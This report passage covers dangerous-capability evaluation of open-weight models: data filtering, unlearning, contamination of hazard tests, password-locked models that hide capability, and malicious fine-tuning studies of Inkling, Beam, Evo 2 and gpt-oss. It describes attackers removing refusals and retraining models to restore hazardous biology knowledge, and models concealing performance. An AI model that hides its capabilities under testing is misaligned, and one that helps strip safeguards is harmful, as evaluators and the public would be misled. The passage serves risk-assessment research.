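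The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from a weak, error-prone model did better than that model but never reached their own full performance, however many demonstrations they saw. A developer who replaces excluded expert material with poor substitutes could therefore get a low score even for a skill the model already has. These experiments cannot show what happens when the model lacks the skill, and Greenblatt and colleagues explicitly exclude large training runs that teach new capabilities.

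*Deep Ignorance* is about models that lack knowledge of hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on ordinary data and others on data with text about that subject filtered out. Their strongest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in a shorter final stage. They then tested the models on the biology part of WMDP.

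Many of those questions could be guessed. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing among four options would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger models the answer options without the questions, and all three still picked the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions. They removed these 405 and used the other 868 as their main multiple-choice test. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model never saw the options side by side and they checked which answer it gave the highest probability. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before any attack.

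| Questions | Unfiltered model | Strongly filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 multiple-choice questions | 52.8 | 39.9 |
| The 405 guessable ones | 73.3 | 49.1 |
| The other 868 | 43.2 | 34.7 |
| 1,076 questions without the options side by side | 36.3 | 24.4 |

The filtered model scored almost 40% on the full multiple-choice test but did no better than chance on the hardest version. A developer who looked only at the full test would think the model knew more than it did. Guessable questions also exaggerated the difference between the two models, which was 24 points on those questions and less than 9 on the others. Perhaps some familiarity with the subject helps a model recognise the odd option out.

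The attack consisted of two passes through the WMDP papers, about 305 million tokens in all. It restored only part of the missing knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues describe the filtered models as resistant throughout its 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards that developers added after pretraining had usually failed within several hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous topics. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking because the knowledge was still in the model, but the same text did not restore knowledge that the filtered models lacked.

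A further experiment comes close to measuring how much an exclusion rule lowers a model's scores. O'Brien and colleagues repeated an attack using the 80,000 documents that their filter had rated most hazardous in the final training stage, instead of the WMDP papers. These documents covered related subjects but did not come from the collection behind the test. When each attack used 150 million tokens, the WMDP papers raised scores more, especially when the model could not compare the answer options. A developer who had excluded the papers and trained on the other documents would have measured less capability.

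It is unclear how much of that difference was real. The WMDP papers may have helped because they are better teaching material, or because the questions came from them. Li and colleagues have not published which question came from which paper, so outsiders cannot remove only the papers behind particular questions. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to write new questions from papers outside the collection and test both models on them. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that the gap would probably shrink if the attacker had everything the filter removed.

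These results are especially relevant to developers who filter dangerous material out of pretraining. If they also keep that material out of elicitation training, the test measures a model that lacks the filtered knowledge, some of which an attacker could restore. Filtering does not always remove the knowledge, however. Casper and colleagues note that it was ineffective when OpenAI tried it on gpt-oss, and say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from less text, need more extensive filtering.

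Current open-weight models also have less left to learn from source papers than the small models in *Deep Ignorance*. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models on 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. The lowest score was 48.3%, while a score of 31% would be above the median for expert biologists. Most of these models therefore perform well before any further training, but they still miss 39% to 52% of the questions. No one has published how many of those missed questions the models could learn to answer from public papers.

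### Inkling and Beam

A developer who does no domain training gets the same result as one whose exclusion rule removes the whole domain. In 2026, two American companies released large open-weight models after hazard tests that, as published, included no domain training.

Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, on July 15. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out worst-case capabilities. For that study, the company trained versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests and ran them on its biology, chemistry and cybersecurity tests. It found no ability to cause harm beyond that of existing open-weight models. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) calls these versions "refusal-suppressed variants". Neither document mentions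 training on biology or cybersecurity material or gives the variants' scores.

The study tests what happens when someone removes Inkling's refusals, but not when someone also teaches the model more about the subject. That could matter, because Thinking Machines itself argues that a meaningful share of biological knowledge consists of specific findings, such as protocols and reagents, that models learn from particular documents and can't work out by reasoning. If so, training Inkling to comply can't supply findings that its original training data lacked, but an attacker could add them by training it on the right papers. Wallace and colleagues did train gpt-oss on biology, but even they counted their small training sets as a limitation.

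Thinking Machines based its decision on marginal risk. Comparing models without domain training can be enough to judge that risk if the training would raise the scores of Inkling and competing models equally. That assumption is hard to check, and the margin in virology is small. On a text-only version of the Virology Capabilities Test that appeared after Inkling's release, Reflection measured 55.5% for Inkling and 56.4% for GLM-5.2, the best of the 13 models. Both were publicly available in July. If training raised Inkling's score by even two points more than GLM-5.2's, Inkling would become the strongest open-weight model on that test.

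Beam, Reflection's first open-weight model, has 501 billion parameters. The technical report, published in November, describes no fine-tuning for the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity tests, not even to remove refusals, although Reflection lists fine-tuning among Beam's intended uses. The company rated the model's effect on biological, chemical and cyber risk as "Limited", meaning that the release makes no material difference compared with similar open-weight models.

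Beam's refusals make that comparison harder to interpret. Beam refused 64.6% of a set of high-risk biology requests, while ten of the other twelve models refused 35.9% or less. In three of the four biology knowledge tests, Reflection counted refusals as wrong answers and didn't record how many there were. In the fourth, Beam refused 4.9% of questions and placed eighth, or sixth when Reflection left refusals out. The effect there is small, as one would expect with harmless questions, but it could be much larger on tasks that look dangerous.

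Reflection also ran a trial in which 20 people without a science background had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and one participant accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Reflection rightly treats the result as weak evidence. Even a trial with hundreds of participants could not have shown whether Beam's low scores came from missing knowledge or from refusals, because Reflection describes no step to remove the refusals. The difference matters because an attacker with the weights could remove the refusals and would then be limited only by the missing knowledge.

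In cybersecurity, the problem may also be missing knowledge. Reflection says it kept exploit collections, malware source code and similar material out of Beam's training data. It then tested Beam on 50 CTF challenges from the security company Irregular, using agent software it had not tuned for security work. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the medium ones, but not the single expert challenge. Reflection acknowledges that better agent software could raise the score materially, but doubts it would change the overall picture. The report doesn't discuss what would happen if someone trained Beam on the missing exploits and malware, which a hostile user would probably add first.

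Both results are best read as lower limits on what an attacker could achieve. Inkling's tests measured a model that didn't refuse but had no extra knowledge, and Beam's measured the model as released. This doesn't show that either release was a mistake. Both companies compared their models with others that anyone could already download, and Beam was rarely ahead of them.

### The cost of each mistake

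Suppose a developer is unsure whether an attacker could bring a model above the danger threshold and puts the probability at p. Publishing a dangerous model would do harm M, and withholding a safe one would cost F. The expected cost of publishing is pM, and the expected cost of withholding is (1 − p)F. Withholding is better when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should withhold the weights whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above 5%. A low score obtained under a strict exclusion rule can make that probability seem smaller than it is. This error matters more when the harm from a missed danger is greater relative to the harm from a false alarm.

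M is large mainly because nobody can recall published weights. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. After users found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and encouraging of self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, so any flaw found after release would have remained in every copy.

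A false alarm also does harm. Thinking Machines argues that without strong open models, a few companies would hold most of the expertise to build and adapt AI. It adds that much of what researchers know about how easily refusals fail comes from studying open weights. Security teams also fine-tune open models to find and repair software flaws. But a developer can reduce this harm without publishing the weights, for example by giving vetted researchers direct access or by letting customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, where it can monitor their use and cut off misuse.

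M is much smaller if equally capable models are already public, because releasing another adds little to what attackers can do. Thinking Machines and Reflection both rely on this argument. The argument holds only if the new model would still be no better than the others after an attacker had trained them all, and a test without domain training cannot establish that.

Given these consequences, a narrow exclusion rule is better for most developers close to a threshold. It removes the test questions and their copies but keeps the papers that an attacker would use. The resulting score may be somewhat too high, especially if the developer chose the papers while consulting the answer key. A developer with the budget for two training runs can also apply a strict rule in one and a permissive rule in the other. For Cedar, the strict run would give a score of 30 and the permissive run 50, and the model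 of an attacker who found only some of the papers would score between the two.

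## How can a real gain be told from memorised answers?

Cedar's two training runs gave scores of 30 and 50, and its developer still has to judge how much of the 20-point difference would help an attacker. A gain on a danger test counts as capability to the extent that it also appears on new tasks of the kind an attacker cares about. The tasks have to be new because a model can recall answers to tasks it has already seen, and they have to be of that kind because the test is meant to predict success on them. Most gains carry over only in part, so the answer is usually some fraction of the gain.

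### One gain, several ranges

Dogwood, another imaginary model, gains 12 points on a test of laboratory troubleshooting after elicitation training. Its developer then writes three sets of new questions, each with a different degree of similarity to the test, and scores the versions of the model from before and after training on each set.

| Questions | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test itself | 40 | 52 | 12 |
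| New questions about the same protocols | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| New questions about other microbiology protocols | 40 | 46 | 6 |
| Failures that working laboratories describe in their own words | 40 | 41 | 1 |

Subtracting the gain on new questions from the gain on the test gives a contamination of 2 points if the attacker's tasks resemble the second row, 6 points if the third and 11 points if the last. The model and its training data are the same in all three cases. A developer therefore can't say how contaminated a score is without saying which tasks the score is supposed to predict.

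MuSR showed a similar pattern, with a large gain on unseen mysteries but almost none on other detective stories. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the objection that a model trained on every common task would be useful even if it generalised poorly to anything else. They accept that training such a model is a valid aim, but doubt that it is the same as coping with unfamiliar tasks. The objection is stronger for dangerous capability tests than for general benchmarks, because an attacker may need help with only one organism or one kind of software. If the developer doesn't know which attacker to expect, a reasonable estimate is an average over several ranges, weighted by how likely each one is.

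The gain on new tasks is harder to measure than to define. Researchers have used four designs, and each rules out a different explanation for a higher score.

### Training on some facts and testing on unrelated ones

Learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help anyone work out when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. If a model trains on the first fact and then does better on the second, the second must already have been in its weights. Deeb and Roger (2024) used this idea in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* to test whether unlearning methods, which are meant to erase chosen knowledge from a trained model, remove that knowledge or only hide it.

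Their experiment has four steps:

1. Apply an unlearning method to a whole set of facts.
2. Divide the facts at random into five groups of 157 questions.
3. Retrain the model on four of the groups.
4. Test it on the fifth, and divide its score by the score of the original model after the same retraining.

The result is the recovery rate. With three unlearning methods, applied mainly to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, it was at least 88% for facts the model had learned in pretraining. Most of the knowledge had therefore been hidden. (For the general-knowledge test MMLU, the researchers divided the questions by subject instead of at random, so that related subjects would stay together.)

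The argument fails if the groups share information, so Deeb and Roger ran a control with invented people and random birth years. They took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on four groups. It scored at most 31.2% on the fifth, where guessing among four options gives 25%. Taking the best of several attempts raises the score a little, so 31.2% is close to the result expected with no transfer.

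A small amount of overlap can change the conclusion. In an early version of the birthday data, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining seemed to recover the unlearned birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced the repeated names, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods.

Deeb and Roger also had to clean WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, before using it. Some of its cybersecurity questions follow one template and require the same skill, such as working out what a piece of code returns. Others ask about the same fact, and one question about a program in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee appears twice. Deeb and Roger removed the template questions by searching for phrases such as "What is the output", then used a similarity measure to remove questions that were too close to each other. Only 785 of the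 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions remained. Most of the removed questions were not duplicates, but a strict threshold was needed to be confident that the remaining questions did not overlap. The cleaned set, WMDP-Deduped, contains almost no questions that test a skill, so it no longer represents the whole of WMDP.

This design suits a model that has knowledge but doesn't show it. The password experiments of Greenblatt and colleagues support the same logic, because training on a restricted set of problems often restored hidden performance on others. Deeb and Roger also tried a harder case, in which they trained a model to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. This lowered its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 98% to 35%. Retraining it on some of them brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%. They warn that the method could still fail if a model hid each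 fact in a separate place.

For a developer, the main limitation is that the design is meant to prevent the model from learning anything that would answer the test. Cedar would score about 30 under it, because the 20 further answers come from papers that teach exactly those facts. A gain under this design is good evidence of capability, but the lack of a gain isn't evidence about what an attacker could teach the model. The design also works badly for skills. As Deeb and Roger point out, it is hard to divide programming into two parts so that practising one doesn't improve the other.

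### Giving every model the same preparation

One model may score higher than another on the same test because it has had more practice with that kind of test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this practice training on the test task. It includes using question-and-answer templates in pretraining, or choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores. To correct for it, the paper proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-relevant data before comparing them.

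The researchers applied this method to 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU than older models trained with the same amount of computing power, and 19 points higher on the school mathematics problems of GSM-8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM-8K. Afterwards, the difference between newer and older models was about half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant.

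To check the explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues deliberately reproduced the gap. They fine-tuned some of the older models on the same data and compared them with the original versions. The fine-tuned models led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM-8K, but the lead disappeared once both groups received the further training.

Another experiment separated knowledge from familiarity with the format. ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense) usually don't list the answer options. They score a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead under this method, but when the same questions were presented as multiple choice, they led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Removing the listed options from MMLU, which is normally multiple choice, eliminated most of their lead there. The newer models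 were better at multiple-choice tests but did not necessarily have more knowledge. Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation, because a model that had memorised them should also have had an advantage when the options were not listed.

The choice of preparation data can greatly affect test scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on the competition problems of MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose a preparation method that needs almost no data. It first uses reinforcement learning to train the model on a single question with a known answer. It then trains the model on the test questions without their answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gives most often.

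They used this method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and on versions that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. The published scores of those versions averaged 27 points higher than the base model's. Once all the models had received the same preparation, the average difference almost disappeared. Some models trained on a stronger model's worked answers, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept a lead, so their training seems to have added more than familiarity.

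Some of the base model's improvement on MATH-500 may be recall, because the random-reward experiments suggested that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably memorised much of that test. Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by practising on half of MATH-500 and testing on the other half, where the models did almost equally well. That check can't detect whether the model had memorised answers from both halves in pretraining. Two of their other findings are less open to this doubt. Llama models showed a similar pattern, and the tests included competition problems from 2025, after the release of Qwen2.5.

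Equal preparation, in which a developer trains its own model and its open-weight rivals on the same biology data, is well suited to judging marginal risk because any remaining lead is unlikely to come from differences in practice. The published tests of Inkling and Beam lack this comparison. But equal preparation only compares models with each other. If the shared data contains test answers, or teaches a trick that works only on that test, every score rises and the ranking may still look sensible. The scores are then useless for comparison with human experts, who have not had the same training. A small or poorly chosen dataset can also make two models look equal when better data would help one of them much more.

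### Testing at increasing distance

Dogwood's developer measured how quickly a gain shrank as the questions became less similar to those on the test. Biologists group viruses into species, related species into genera, and related genera into families, which gives such an experiment a natural scale of similarity.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) used this scale in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* to study Evo 2, an open-weight model that predicts DNA sequences as a language model predicts text. To reduce misuse, Evo 2's developers had trained it without sequences from viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. Wei and colleagues built a set of tests called BioRiskEval to see how much of the missing ability fine-tuning could restore.

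In the closest comparison, they trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on all but one species in a genus and tested it on the omitted species, once with papillomaviruses and once with herpesviruses. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better. Within 50 training steps, perplexity on the omitted species fell to about the same level as on harmless sequences from Evo 2's pretraining data.

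They then left out a whole genus and trained on the rest of its family. For the papillomaviruses, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity by about 20% but left it above that of the harmless sequences. For the herpesviruses, 2,000 steps produced no significant improvement. Training had improved prediction of sequences from close relatives, but it helped only weakly, or not at all, with more distant ones.

The test task can also differ from the training task. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes, then compared its ranking of mutations by their effect on a virus with laboratory measurements. Fine-tuning raised the correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The higher figure is close to the result for ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not removed such viruses from its training data. Evo 2's training data contained genomes but no measurements, so the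 model can't have memorised the answers. However, the data probably included genomes from the same viruses, so the result doesn't show that the skill extends to unfamiliar ones.

A third test shows why the choice of task matters. After fine-tuning on influenza genomes, the model quickly became much better at predicting them, but its internal activity was only slightly more useful for predicting how severe an infection would be. Wei and colleagues conclude that perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts genomes, may be a poor guide to the more worrying ability to predict severity. A developer who reported only the improvement in perplexity would have reported a large gain, even though the model had barely improved at the task of concern.

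This does not make Evo 2 a practical weapon. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a summary of the work for general readers by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes a correlation of about 0.2 as far too low for reliable malicious use.

A fading gain also doesn't prove safety, because an attacker doesn't need transfer from related viruses if data on the target itself is public. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, makes this point about filtering. It cites the BioRiskEval results and a second study of Evo 2, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), as evidence that leaving data out slows attackers without stopping them.

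The steps on the scale may not be equally hard either. The missing papillomavirus genus had 220 test sequences and the missing herpesvirus genus had 3,905, and some groups may be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to their distance from the training data. Outside biology, developers usually have no agreed scale and must decide whether a question about a different microbe is further from the training data than one about a different technique. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend always reporting a related benchmark alongside the main one, and choosing one on which the model scores well above chance so that any improvement can show.

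### Writing new questions of the same difficulty

The most direct way to find out whether a model has memorised a test is to write a similar new one. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM-8K. People wrote all of them without help from language models.

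Much of the work went into matching the difficulty. The writers received example problems and were told how many steps a solution should take. A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any on which the two answers differed. They also matched the size of the answers, because models make more mistakes with large numbers. Then they checked the result in three ways:

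- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones.
- Two older models, whose training data predated GSM-8K, did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate the original problems word for word tended to have larger drops, which suggests memorisation was one cause. Even so, most of a contaminated model's score reflected real ability. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new set but still solved more than half of it, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

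An annual competition supplies new questions without this effort, but their difficulty varies. *MathArena* (2025) uses human contestants' results to correct for this. If the score reached by the top 10% of contestants falls from one year to the next, a model's expected score falls accordingly. On AIME, an American school mathematics competition, many models did 10% to 20% better on the 2024 questions than their 2025 results would predict, and one did about 40% better. The 2024 questions had been online for longer, so leaks into training data are the likely reason.

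A lower score on new questions may also mean that they are harder, even after careful matching. In image recognition, models scored 11.7 points lower on a new test set that another group had built for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to how that group had matched difficulty. The group had shown each photograph to about ten people, asked whether it showed the object on its label, and chosen new photographs with the same level of agreement as the old ones. With so few judges, some confusing photographs got high agreement by luck. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 new judges about each photograph, average agreement was 80.7% for the new photographs and 85.2% for the old. After they corrected for this, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

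The same mistake is easy to make with a danger test. Suppose that newly written questions are harder on average than the old ones, and that the developer keeps those that four out of five experts can answer. Some of these will be hard questions on which the experts happened to do well. In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, the selected set is a mixture of items with the intended difficulty and items that are typical of the unselected pool. The share with the intended difficulty is

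n / (n + k)

where n is the number of judges per item, and k is larger when the items in the pool differ less from one another. In their illustration k is 4. With ten judges, 71% of the selected set then has the intended difficulty, and with five judges only 56%. Asking different experts to answer the selected questions would expose the problem.

A developer can also use a model that has not had the domain training to measure the difference in difficulty between the old and new questions. Alder scored 38% on the old questions before this training and 51.5% after it, when 20 of them had leaked. Suppose that on 200 new questions it scores 35% before and 43% after. The trained model does 8.5 points worse on the new questions than on the old ones. The untrained model does 3 points worse, which suggests that the new questions are about 3 points harder. The other 5.5 points are due to contamination.

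This correction assumes that the untrained model had not seen the old test in pretraining. If it had, part of its 3-point drop would be contamination, and subtracting it would hide that contamination. A discrepancy of 5.5 points could also easily be luck, because a score of 46% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points (the square root of 0.46 × 0.54 / 200). With 1,205 questions, as in GSM1k, the standard error is 1.4 points.

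Rewriting the old questions takes less work than writing new ones, and it will reveal whether a model has memorised the exact wording. But a model that has learned the underlying answer will pass the rewritten test too. New questions in the same style are less vulnerable to this problem, though a trick that exploits the style will still work on them. Equal scores on old and new questions show that a model didn't memorise the old ones, but its skill may be limited to questions of that type.

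### Three hard cases

Suppose Alder trains on the table of growth temperatures that contains the answer to the yeast question. Its developer can test what it learned by asking about another microbe in the table, then about a failure on yeast plates that has nothing to do with temperature, and then about a microbe that isn't in the table. If only the answer to the yeast question improves, Alder has learned one number. If its answers about other microbes in the table improve as well, the gain is real for anyone who works with those microbes. Better answers about the unrelated failure and the unlisted microbe would suggest that Alder has become better at diagnosing failed experiments.

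That still leaves out an attacker who trains on papers chosen for a different problem. To estimate what such an attacker could achieve, the developer has to repeat the whole procedure. A second team, which knows the subject but hasn't seen the questions, could collect papers and train a fresh copy of Alder. If this copy gains about as much on its test as the first copy did on the original test, the original score was a fair estimate.

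A synthetic training set that copies the test's format is harder to judge, because practising a format can reveal knowledge the model already has as well as teach it test-taking tricks. For example, the developer might generate thousands of laboratory protocols, each with one planted error and five possible explanations. As a control, the developer could train another copy of Alder on cooking recipes with planted errors and the same layout. If the recipes raise the score from 38% to 41% and the protocols raise it to 46%, about 3 of the 8 points come from the format.

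Whether those 3 points count depends on which questions the recipe-trained copy newly gets right. The developer can ask the original model those questions in plain words, without the five options. If the original can answer them, the practice only helped the copy show knowledge the model already had, which an attacker could have got by asking in plain words. If it can't, the copy has probably only learned to spot the explanation that looks out of place.

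In the third case, the test item is itself a step an attacker needs. For example, a CTF challenge may be built around a real flaw in widely used software. Recalling how to exploit that flaw counts as capability because the same method may work on every computer that still runs the faulty version, whereas the secret string that proves success is useless outside the exercise.

The test score can understate such a gain. If an attack has five independent steps and the model completes each one 60% of the time, it completes the whole attack about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Once it has memorised one step perfectly, that rises to about 13% (0.6⁴), while its score on a 200-item test rises by less than half a percentage point. The gain matters less if the method is already public and easy to find, since the attacker could have looked it up and put it in the prompt. The developer can test whether the model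 can use what it has memorised by including the step in a longer exercise with different wording and layout. If the model carries out the step in that exercise, removing the item as contaminated would make the model look safer than it is.

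## What did OpenAI's gpt-oss study train on, and what did it hold out?

Developers rarely publish enough about elicitation training for outsiders to check whether it overlaps with the tests. The fullest account is of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues name the biology datasets they trained it on and the tests they gave it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds details about the tests and the outside experts who reviewed the method. Neither document reports how much the biology training data overlaps with the biology tests, but the lists of datasets and tests show where overlap was likely, and the scores limit how much it could have mattered.

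### The biology data and the biology tests

The training used reinforcement learning, and the model could search the web as it worked. Four of the datasets were public benchmarks, which OpenAI gave up as tests by training on them:

- the biology questions in GPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test
- the biology and chemistry questions in WMDP
- Cloning Scenarios, the part of LAB-Bench on planning cloning experiments
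- BioLP-bench, in which a model has to find the mistake that makes a laboratory protocol fail

OpenAI added several datasets of its own. One, made with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, contained brainstorming exercises about tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists pick up in the laboratory and seldom write down. Another contained multiple-choice questions on organic chemistry. A third trained gpt-oss to find errors that OpenAI's model o3 had inserted into protocols from the internet. The mixture also included the anti-refusal data and the browsing exercises behind OpenAI's Deep Research product.

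OpenAI ran four biology tests itself. ProtocolQA has 108 questions from LAB-Bench, each of which describes an experiment that failed because of an error in a published protocol and asks how to fix it. Gryphon Free Response asks for long answers about the stages of making a biological weapon. Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting, also made with Gryphon, is multiple-choice. TroubleshootingBench resembles ProtocolQA but uses unpublished protocols. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio supplied four more tests: a text-only version of the Virology Capabilities Test, and one each on human pathogens, molecular biology methods, and expertise that only a few biologists have.

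The table lists the pairs of training data and tests with something in common.

| Training data | Test | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols with errors inserted by o3 | ProtocolQA | The task, and possibly the source protocols |
| Protocols with errors inserted by o3 | TroubleshootingBench | The task |
| BioLP-bench | ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench | The task |
| Cloning Scenarios | ProtocolQA | The benchmark family, LAB-Bench |
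| Gryphon brainstorming exercises | Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | The supplier and the subject |
| Gryphon brainstorming exercises | Gryphon Free Response | The supplier |
| WMDP biology | SecureBio's virology and pathogen tests | One of the makers, and listed answer options |
| GPQA biology and organic chemistry | Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Listed answer options |

The shared maker in the WMDP row is the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. It helped build WMDP and, according to Meta, developed the two SecureBio tests with SecureBio.

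None of these links proves contamination. The same people wrote Cloning Scenarios and ProtocolQA, but planning how to join pieces of DNA is a different task from repairing a failed protocol. OpenAI also removed the answer options from ProtocolQA, so learning to eliminate unlikely options would not help. Removing them seems to have made the test much harder. With the options, DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.9% in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), close to the 79.0% of human experts. A later version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 23.8% on OpenAI's test without the options.

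The protocols with errors inserted by o3 are the closest match to ProtocolQA, which also uses published protocols with errors inserted. When OpenAI gave models a browser for the test, it blocked protocols.io, a public collection of protocols, which suggests that some of the test's original protocols are there. If OpenAI took its training protocols from the same site, the model may have trained on some of the protocols behind the test. Wallace and colleagues do not say whether they removed those protocols.

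OpenAI calls the Tacit Knowledge test uncontaminated because it made the test in-house with Gryphon and never published it. That rules out copies on the public web, but the test could still overlap with a training set on the same subject from Gryphon. Only OpenAI can compare the two.

### The review of ProtocolQA

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that ProtocolQA results could largely determine whether OpenAI rated a model as "High" in biology. OpenAI considered o3 close to that threshold, and o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four tests, all but ProtocolQA.

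METR was one of three outside reviewers, along with SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. OpenAI showed them an early draft, unpublished details of the training data and results for o4-mini, a closed model that it had already put through malicious fine-tuning. The reviewers could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations.

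Two of METR's requests concerned ProtocolQA (METR, 2025). It asked OpenAI to train on data more like the test, because a model that hadn't practiced finding errors in protocols might score below what an attacker could achieve. OpenAI did so using the protocols that o3 had altered. METR also asked for more checks that the test was sound. An earlier version of ProtocolQA turned out to have overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran every model.

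The new training data made a low score on ProtocolQA more convincing but a high score less convincing. If gpt-oss had scored well after training on altered protocols from the internet, it would have been unclear how much of the score came from better troubleshooting and how much from familiarity with the protocols. OpenAI therefore built TroubleshootingBench, which it describes in the model card as similar to ProtocolQA but uncontaminated.

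Scientists with doctorates in fields such as virology and genetics wrote the test, using protocols they had used in the laboratory and that were not available online. If a protocol came from a publication, the writer had to change several steps substantially. For each protocol, they wrote three short-answer questions about an experiment that fails after someone performs a step incorrectly. After review, 52 of more than 100 protocols remained. Twelve other experts answered one question per protocol, and models answered the same 52 questions. The threshold is the experts' 80th-percentile score, 36.4%.

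TroubleshootingBench is a good check for memorisation because the model can't have read its protocols. It is a weaker check for tricks that exploit the task, because the o3 exercises also train a model to find an inserted error. Unlike ProtocolQA's glaring errors, those in TroubleshootingBench are realistic slips, such as breaking up a tissue sample in the wrong way, which offers some protection because a model can't find them just by looking for an odd number.

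The protection against memorised protocols lasts only while the protocols stay private. OpenAI was still using both tests in December 2025, for GPT-5.2-Codex. Laurent and colleagues made the protocols longer and more complex in their successor to ProtocolQA, but they sometimes inserted the errors directly into the published document, so overlap with source material remains a risk.

Another recommendation in the model card was to drop ProtocolQA from the risk criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying this would leave a major gap. METR, also dissatisfied with the criteria, wanted to know which expert baselines a model would have to beat to count as High, and why. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it did not share them.

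### Scores before and after training

Wallace and colleagues report scores at several stages, so readers can see what each addition did. The scores below are percentages. The o3 in the last column is a version that doesn't refuse and has a browser.

| Test | gpt-oss as released | After anti-refusal training | With browsing added | With biology data added | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 |
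| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Gryphon Free Response | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 |

From start to finish, gpt-oss gained 1.7 points on ProtocolQA and 2.7 on TroubleshootingBench. Both gains could be due to chance. The choice of questions alone can produce a standard error of about 4 points for a score near 28% on ProtocolQA's 108 questions, and about 6 points for a score near 26% on TroubleshootingBench's 52. The ProtocolQA score also fell 4 points after anti-refusal training, even though the model had not refused any of the questions before, which is another sign of how much these scores vary.

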